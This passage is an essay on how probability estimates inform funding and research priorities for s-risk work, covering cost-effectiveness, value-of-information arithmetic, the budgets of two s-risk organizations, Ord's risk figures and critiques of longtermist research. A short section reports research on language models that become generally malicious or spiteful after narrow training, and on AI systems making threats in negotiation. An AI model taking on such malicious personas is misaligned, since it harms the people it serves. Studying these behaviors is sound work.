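Suppose a specific project has a 51% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 49% chance of doing 100 units of harm, so its expected value is 2. A broad project has an 80% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 20% chance of doing 5 units of harm, so its expected value is 7. The broad project is safer, and even a person with no aversion to risk would choose it. But this comparison favors the broad project only if the two projects affect stakes of a similar size. If the specific project's effects were a thousand times larger, its expected value would be 2,000. Tomasik answers that wisdom and cooperation also affect the largest stakes, since wiser people will handle whatever astronomical or even infinite possibilities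 turn out to be real. That is plausible, but the case for robustness then depends on how much today's broad work influences the far future, which nobody has measured.

Tomasik suggests a rough way to check whether a judgment is robust. In his example, a boy called Andrew starts out against giving blood because he dislikes needles. Over the years he discovers five further considerations, which he scores as 3, −5, −2, 10 and −1, and he changes his mind several times. Their average is 1, with a standard error of 2.6, so he has almost no idea whether the next one will favor giving blood. By contrast, nearly everything anyone could think of counts against starting fights with strangers, so the next consideration probably will too. Tomasik acknowledges that later discoveries may be larger than earlier ones and that the scores depend on how someone divides up the considerations. Vinding told him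 that the considerations also affect one another in complicated ways. Scored like this, most s-risk projects would look more like giving blood than like starting fights.

Tomasik doesn't think people should always choose the broadest project. He thinks it is possible to "go too meta", and he favors spreading concern for wild animals now instead of waiting for society to catch up.

### Disagreements that words can hide

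Two reviewers might both give s-risks a "fairly high" priority. One thinks an s-risk has a 5% chance of happening but hardly anything can be done about it. The other thinks the chance is 0.01% but a few well-placed people could prevent most of it. They would support quite different projects, but without writing down their numbers, which would show the disagreement immediately, they might not notice it until they had to choose a project.

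Karnofsky concedes much of this in the GiveWell post. He finds it very hard to explain which perspectives he uses and how he weighs them. He has seen intelligent cluster thinkers give a single unconvincing reason when asked for their reasons, perhaps because they were weighing many things at once and could name only one. He says that GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimates have probably been more useful for clarifying and debating its staff's views than for showing which charities are best.

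He replies that transparency and good judgment are different things. When a decision is very uncertain, people have to guess the most important numbers in a formula, and he thinks they can often reach whatever conclusion they want. A precise figure for the value of space colonization is also an intuition, and not obviously a better one than an overall impression of the choice.

He therefore uses sequence thinking to generate and discuss ideas, and cluster thinking to make the final choice. He thinks the world needs more sequence thinking than cluster thinking, because most people rely far too much on what seems normal. On this approach, the two reviewers would write down their probabilities and argue about them, but wouldn't rank the causes by the product of those probabilities alone. They would still have to explain how much weight they gave the product, and they could disagree about that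 without noticing.

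## What part do the numbers play in real funding and research decisions?

The two organizations that specialize in s-risks, the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Center for Reducing Suffering, say almost nothing about probabilities when they explain their work or ask for money. They make a qualitative case based on their values, the ways an s-risk could come about, and what other people neglect.

### Two small budgets

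The Center on Long-Term Risk began in 2013 with volunteers and no expenses, and spent $28,422 in 2014, according to its *Transparency* (2026). *Financial history CENTER ON LONG-TERM RISK*, from the Charity Commission for England and Wales, shows spending of £1.72 million in the accounts to the end of 2022, £2.01 million in 2023 and £2.36 million in 2024. Income fell from £3.38 million to £2.31 million over the same period. The center's *2025 Budget* comes to about £1.5 million, including £880,000 for employees, but it leaves out the fund that supports other people's work on s-risks, so it isn't comparable with the earlier totals.

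The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes two main lines of research, both about AI:

- **Personas.** Training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can make it act maliciously in general. The Center helped to discover this effect and has worked on ways to prevent it. It is also studying what kinds of training might make a model spiteful.
- **Safe Pareto improvements.** These are changes to how parties bargain that leave each of them at least as well off as they would otherwise have been. For example, two AI systems might agree in advance that if their negotiations fail, they will carry out a harmless substitute for their threats. The Center is drafting policies to propose to AI companies.

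A smaller third program studies when it is safe to act on either of these, because both could backfire. Much of that research isn't public.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Plans* lists three criteria for choosing its main research topic that year: tractability, fit with the team, and chances to collaborate with others. These criteria make sense for an organization already committed to s-risks, since the overall probability of an s-risk is the same whichever topic it picks. But the topics target different s-risks, so the relative probability of those scenarios should still matter. The reasons the Center gives are qualitative. It finds malicious personas especially worrying from an s-risk perspective, and it believes that other people who have thought a lot about s-risks broadly share its enthusiasm for safe Pareto improvements.

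The Center for Reducing Suffering is much smaller. In its fundraising post *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025), it put its usual budget at about $125,000 a year and expected to need at least $200,000 in 2026. Its seven staff, many of them part-time, are equivalent to about five full-time people, and one co-founder doesn't need a regular salary. According to the post, all its money comes from individual donors, and $100,000 would keep its key staff, while $200,000 would pay for the equivalent of three full-time people.

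The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Strategic plan* bases its case for s-risk work on three values: a focus on suffering, equal concern for every sentient being, and equal concern for suffering at any time. The plan then calls it "plausible" that preventing worst-case futures is the most effective way to reduce suffering. An accompanying chart shows how the Center's activities should lead to less suffering and gives a confidence level for each connection. This is the closest either organization comes to putting its uncertainty on a scale, but the confidence levels apply to the steps in a plan, not to the probability of an s-risk.

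The two groups differ most over AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk concentrates on it, while the Center for Reducing Suffering says it is agnostic about how best to influence powerful AI, because it doesn't know whether, when or in what form such systems will emerge. A rough estimate could help here. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Baumann discusses the argument that people should act as if superintelligent AI is coming, even if they think it unlikely, because they could have far more influence if it does. He sees some merit in this but doubts that the difference in influence is several orders of magnitude. If someone gives superintelligence a 10% chance and expects ten times as much influence if it comes, the AI work is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1, against 0.9 for work that only matters if it doesn't. A modest change in either guess would reverse the result. Neither group gives these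 two guesses in its plans.

### How the field chose its subject

Large numbers seem to have mattered most at the beginning of s-risk research. One of the first s-risk researchers, writing on an effective altruism forum, says that most research meant to do good starts from a problem and asks how to fix it. The early s-risk researchers instead started from outcomes that would be overwhelmingly bad by their own values, then asked whether anything like them could happen and looked for the most likely and most severe versions. They took up the topic because of its possible scale, not because they had any particular reason to think s-risks likely or easy to prevent.

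The writer sees several problems with this approach. Anyone who searches for the worst risks is prone to the optimizer's curse, and anyone who looks for reasons a scenario might happen will usually find some. The approach also ignores tractability. Preventing an s-risk caused by AI requires predicting what happens after people build a transformative system, which is far beyond anything forecasting research has tested.

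It also affected who joined. People came because of their values, and few had the technical background that the most promising projects need. The writer therefore asks AI alignment researchers to watch for opportunities, since they are better placed to understand how future systems will work. The Center on Long-Term Risk's work with language models is partly a move in that direction.

This is a reason to discount probability estimates from within the field somewhat, and to value estimates from people who had no prior interest in the answer. It doesn't show that s-risks are unlikely, because people often find real dangers by looking for the worst thing that could happen, as engineers do when they test a bridge.

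### Dividing money among worldviews

The institutional donors listed by the Center on Long-Term Risk are Macroscopic Ventures, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Community Foundation Ireland. The list doesn't include their reasons, so we can't tell from it whether any of them relied on an estimate of s-risks. Other funders describe their methods in general terms. In *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, the philanthropic adviser Longview tells donors to its pooled fund that its investigations focus on how far a project reduces global catastrophic risks. An s-risk donor would also want to know a project's effect on risk, but this description doesn't explain how Longview estimates it.

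Coefficient Giving limits the influence of any one estimate by dividing its money among worldviews, an approach Karnofsky described in 2016, when he was running Open Philanthropy. A worldview is a set of debatable beliefs that favors a certain kind of giving, such as the belief that the far future matters most, or that animal suffering matters nearly as much as human suffering. The funder gives substantial resources to each worldview it finds plausible, even if one of them implies that its causes do vastly more good than all the others.

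Invented numbers can illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose a funder with $100 million sets aside $40 million for global health, $30 million for animals and $30 million for the far future. It divides the far-future pot among problems in proportion to their scale times their solvability, as in the budget example at the start. S-risks start with 1% of that pot.

| S-risk estimate | S-risk money with three pots | S-risk money if the far-future pot were the whole budget |
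|---|---|---|
| Original | $0.3 million | $1 million |
| 1,000 times higher | $27 million | $91 million |
| 1 million times higher | almost $30 million | almost $100 million |

Suppose a funder splits its money into three pots, one for global health, one for animal welfare, and one for extinction and s-risks. It then can't move money from malaria nets or hen welfare to s-risks, however high its s-risk estimate is. But a high estimate can still lead it to move nearly all the money from extinction work to s-risks, because they share a pot. A funder who worries about this could also limit how much any one problem gets within a pot.

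Dividing the money into pots makes part of the decision independent of the estimates, because someone has to choose how many pots there are, how large each one is, and which causes belong in each. In the example, if a funder set up a separate $5 million pot for suffering-focused views and most of it went to s-risks, they would receive more than ten times their original amount without any change in the probabilities. But work on s-risks would then compete for that money with work on farmed animals, whose suffering is much easier to document.

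*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), a critique of research on existential risk, lists Open Philanthropy's grants up to December 2021: $196 million for potential risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $37 million for other projects related to global catastrophic risks. Some of the AI grants had nothing to do with existential risk. The Center on Long-Term Risk's total spending in 2024 was about 1% of the sum of those grants, though the grants cover several years.

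The early researcher who described the field's origins makes a similar argument for dividing effort among values. On this view, people who care about the far future should plan their work together, as a portfolio that reflects the range of their moral views. S-risks should then get significant attention, unless they prove intractable even for the people best placed to work on them. People can accept this without holding a suffering-focused view, because helping others' values a great deal while giving up little of their own is reasonable cooperation.

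The same writer uses the portfolio to answer the worry that alignment research might increase s-risks. The argument is that because alignment research could either raise or lower s-risks, its net effect is probably smaller than that of measures aimed directly at them, so doing both should reduce s-risks overall. This is reasonable if "effect" means the best-guess expected effect. But alignment research could still have a large effect in a direction nobody can predict, and a few targeted projects might not be enough to offset it.

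### What would it cost to lower the risk?

An evaluator could try to price s-risk work by dividing the money spent by the resulting reduction in probability. At its 2024 rate, the Center on Long-Term Risk would spend about £24 million over ten years. Suppose this removed a thousandth of a 1% risk, one of the combinations used earlier for the whole field. The risk would fall by 1 in 100,000, so each one-in-a-million reduction would cost about £2.4 million. If the money removed only a millionth of a 0.1% risk, each one-in-a-million reduction would cost about £24 billion.

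The two prices differ by a factor of 10,000, and an evaluator could not tell from the Center's work so far which is closer to the truth. Neither organization offers a price like this in its appeals for 2026. That seems wise, because donors would probably remember the figure without its range.

Donors can instead evaluate an organization's more immediate results. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that OpenAI and Anthropic followed up on its research on personas, and that its summer fellowship received a record number of applications and took on four people. Other researchers' interest is some evidence that the work is good, but much weaker evidence that it makes s-risks less likely, since the companies have their own reasons to want well-behaved models. A donor who gives on this basis is trusting the organization's judgment about how the research would reduce s-risks.

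### When research is worth its cost

If an estimate is too uncertain to act on, a funder could pay someone to improve it. Baumann's example of spending eight years out of ten looking for a project ten times as good assumes that the search succeeds. Let *q* be the chance that it does, and suppose that if it fails, she spends the last two years on her original project. Searching is worthwhile if

2 × (10*q* + 1 − *q*) > 10,

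which means that *q* has to be above 4/9, or about 44%. If she had only a 10% chance of finding the better project, she could justify spending at most about 47% of her time on the search. The example is a good argument for research when the gap between projects is large and someone can find out which is better. For s-risks, the second condition is the difficult one.

A study has value only if it could change what someone does. Suppose a funder can support hen welfare campaigns worth 10 units or an s-risk project with a 10% chance of being worth 50 units and a 90% chance of being worth nothing. The project's expected value is 5 units, so without more information she would fund the hen campaigns. A perfect study would lead her to switch in the 10% of cases where the project is worth 50, for an average of 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 10 = 14 units. She could spend almost 29% of her budget on that study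 and still do more good than by funding the hen campaigns without it.

Real studies make mistakes. The table shows how much of her budget a study is worth if it gives the wrong answer in a certain share of cases, whichever answer is true:

| Share of wrong answers | Average value, before paying for the study | Largest share of the budget worth spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14 | 29% |
| 10% | 12.7 | 21% |
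| 20% | 11.4 | 12% |
| 30% | 10.1 | 1% |
| 40% | 10 | 0% |

If the study's error rate is above about 31%, even a favorable result leaves the project worth less than 10, so she would choose the hens whatever the study found. Research on s-risks gets almost no feedback, and nobody knows its error rate.

A study can also add little when the stakes are astronomical. If the project had a 10% chance of being worth 50 million units, its expected value would be 5 million and she would choose it immediately. A perfect study would add only 9 units, by letting her switch to the hens if the project turned out to be worth nothing. Research on the probability of s-risks is therefore most useful to people who find the choice close. It is of little use to someone who maximizes expected value with astronomical numbers, or to someone who would reject s-risk work at any probability.

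Learning whether a project helps or harms is usually worth more than learning how large the stakes are. Suppose a project is equally likely to do 100 units of good or 100 units of harm. Learning which it would do is worth 50 units on average, because the funder could go ahead only in the good case. Learning that the stakes are twice as large is worth nothing, because the project's expected value would still be zero. This supports the Center on Long-Term Risk's plan to hire a researcher to study when its interventions could backfire, though reliable answers to that question are the hardest to get.

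The value of a study also depends on how much money it can redirect. At the exchange rate in the Center for Reducing Suffering's appeal ($200,000 to about £150,000), the two s-risk organizations together spend roughly $3.3 million a year. In a choice like the one above, a study that gets the wrong answer 20% of the time would be worth at most $400,000 to them, but $12 million to a funder with $100 million. Rethink Priorities (2025), which compares causes partly to help funders decide, put its core budget for 2026 at $7.5 million. The s-risk groups probably can't afford to do this kind of research thoroughly themselves, and it makes more sense for a large funder to pay for it.

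Waiting is another way to get information. The early researcher quoted above thinks it may be too soon to design safeguards against s-risks, and that the work will become easier once people know what transformative AI looks like. Both the researcher and the Center for Reducing Suffering are trying to prepare in the meantime, and the Center compares its efforts to build a community and a body of research to investing money now and spending it later.

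### How precise should a published figure look?

The best-known estimates of existential risk are in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at 1 in 6, including 1 in 10 from AI that isn't aligned with human values and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. He warns that these figures are not precise or completely objective, and that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower".

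One reviewer on an effective altruism forum was surprised that he mentioned only a factor of three. The reviewer suspected that someone could reasonably be unsure about the order of magnitude even after years of thought. We have far less data on some risks than on asteroids, and an estimate of 1 in 10 could be 100 times too high, though not 100 times too low.

A commenter defended Ord by pointing out that the figures describe his beliefs. Many of them are powers of ten, and rounding to the nearest power of ten on a logarithmic scale introduces an error of at most a factor of √10, or about 3. On this reading, Ord only means that he doesn't expect new information to move him to a different power of ten. This could explain the factor of three, but the claim still seems very confident. The reviewer also thought Ord might have meant that a factor of three would be unsurprising and larger errors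 were possible.

The two also disagreed about whether it means anything to call Ord's figures accurate. The commenter thought it basically doesn't, because the events are too few and too distant to test his calibration, meaning whether things he gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. The reviewer replied that people can still judge a credence as more or less reasonable given the evidence. The reviewer seems right, since giving asteroids a 50% chance of ending civilization this century would be an obvious mistake.

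How people define the event can matter more than how they round the number. The reviewer couldn't tell whether Ord's 1 in 10 for AI includes systems that faithfully serve a malicious owner, or only those that escape control. This difference is important to people who study s-risks, because a cruel ruler with an obedient AI is one of their main scenarios. Specialists also disagree widely. In a survey connected with an AI safety summit, their estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%.

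The reviewer still thought Ord was right to publish, because readers can see where they disagree with him and get a rough idea of the odds. One drawback is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one hears. The reviewer's own views moved significantly towards Ord's simply because Ord had thought about the subject for longer. The only comparable set of estimates the reviewer knew of came from an informal 2008 survey at the institute where Ord worked, so agreement between the two sets might not be independent evidence. The reviewer responded by collecting many people's estimates in a public database.

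Anchoring is a bigger danger with s-risks because there are so few figures to compare. Baumann's minimum of 0.1% could easily become the number everybody repeats. Publishing a range and the decision it is meant to inform would be less misleading. Some philosophers who use Ord's figures to argue for more spending on preventing catastrophes point out that their conclusions often hold as long as the risk is above some low value. An s-risk researcher who can state such a threshold doesn't need to defend a precise figure, but she still has to defend the claim that the risk exceeds the threshold.

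### Whose assumptions set the priorities?

In the revised version of *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that the problem goes beyond precision, because a number makes a personal judgment look scientific to the public and because anyone who calculates the expected value of preventing a catastrophe must first choose a theory of what is valuable. A reader who sees only the result can't tell how much of it comes from evidence and how much from the author's moral views.

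Their main target is an approach to existential risk that combines three beliefs:

- total utilitarianism, which aims for the largest possible sum of well-being
- transhumanism, which values moving beyond human biology
- strong longtermism

They argue that few people hold all three views. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, and only some of those would be total utilitarians. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% were male and the median age was in the early thirties. Yet researchers who take this approach have influenced the United Nations and the British government, and wealthy donors support them.

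Cremer and Kemp argue that relying on one unusual view is risky when nobody knows which moral theory is right, though they note that being unrepresentative doesn't make a view false. They also worry about the remedies, because governments have often used emergencies to take powers that they then kept, and could use a threat to all of humanity to justify almost anything. For example, nuclear weapons led the United States to give one person the authority to launch an attack.

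They propose that researchers state their moral assumptions openly, study how likely catastrophes are separately from how bad they would be, include people with different views, and let the public deliberate about which risks to take. They also suggest a simple plausibility threshold to keep attention away from very improbable or fictional events. This threshold would face the same difficulties as the other probability thresholds.

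Cremer and Kemp's criticism doesn't quite fit s-risk researchers. Most of them reject the idea that more happy lives can easily make up for suffering, and Knutsson's objection to imposing risks on people who never consented resembles Cremer and Kemp's concerns. But the s-risk field is even smaller than the one they criticize, and its moral views are at least as unusual. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Trustees' report* (2024) lists Baumann and Max Daniel among the trustees who served that year, and Baumann also works at the Center for Reducing Suffering with Vinding. So the same few people wrote much of the case for s-risk work and help run the organizations that do it. To their credit, they also wrote many of the objections to it, and several of the strongest criticisms, including the arguments about cluelessness and about where expected suffering lies, come from people at the two organizations.

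Cremer and Kemp suggest that it would be easier to agree on which dystopias most moral theories reject than on what humanity's potential is. Futures full of extreme suffering are a natural place to start, because people with very different values can agree that they are terrible. This makes the concept of an s-risk less tied to one worldview than the concept of an existential risk as the loss of vast future happiness. But for most people, ranking s-risks above poverty or extinction depends on Baumann's three premises.

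Cremer and Kemp argue that scholars of existential risk deliberately seek influence and get it, in response to the objection that researchers only publish ideas and others decide whether to act on them. The s-risk groups have far less money and influence, but the Center on Long-Term Risk intends to propose policies to AI companies, and a successful proposal could affect people who have never heard of the debate.

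A stronger reply to their call for democracy is that the likely victims of s-risks are future people, animals and perhaps digital minds, none of whom can take part in a public deliberation. The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that society already ignores those who lack political power or representation, such as farmed animals and future generations. A representative group of people in most countries would probably support factory farming, at least in practice. A small group that had let majority opinion set its priorities might never have worked on animal suffering.

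Public deliberation therefore seems more suitable for decisions that impose more on other people. A donor who pays for research on digital suffering imposes little on anyone and doesn't need a majority to agree. If an organization proposed restricting everyone's freedom to prevent an s-risk, the people affected would have a much stronger claim to be consulted, and a private estimate of 0.1% would be a poor reason to overrule them.
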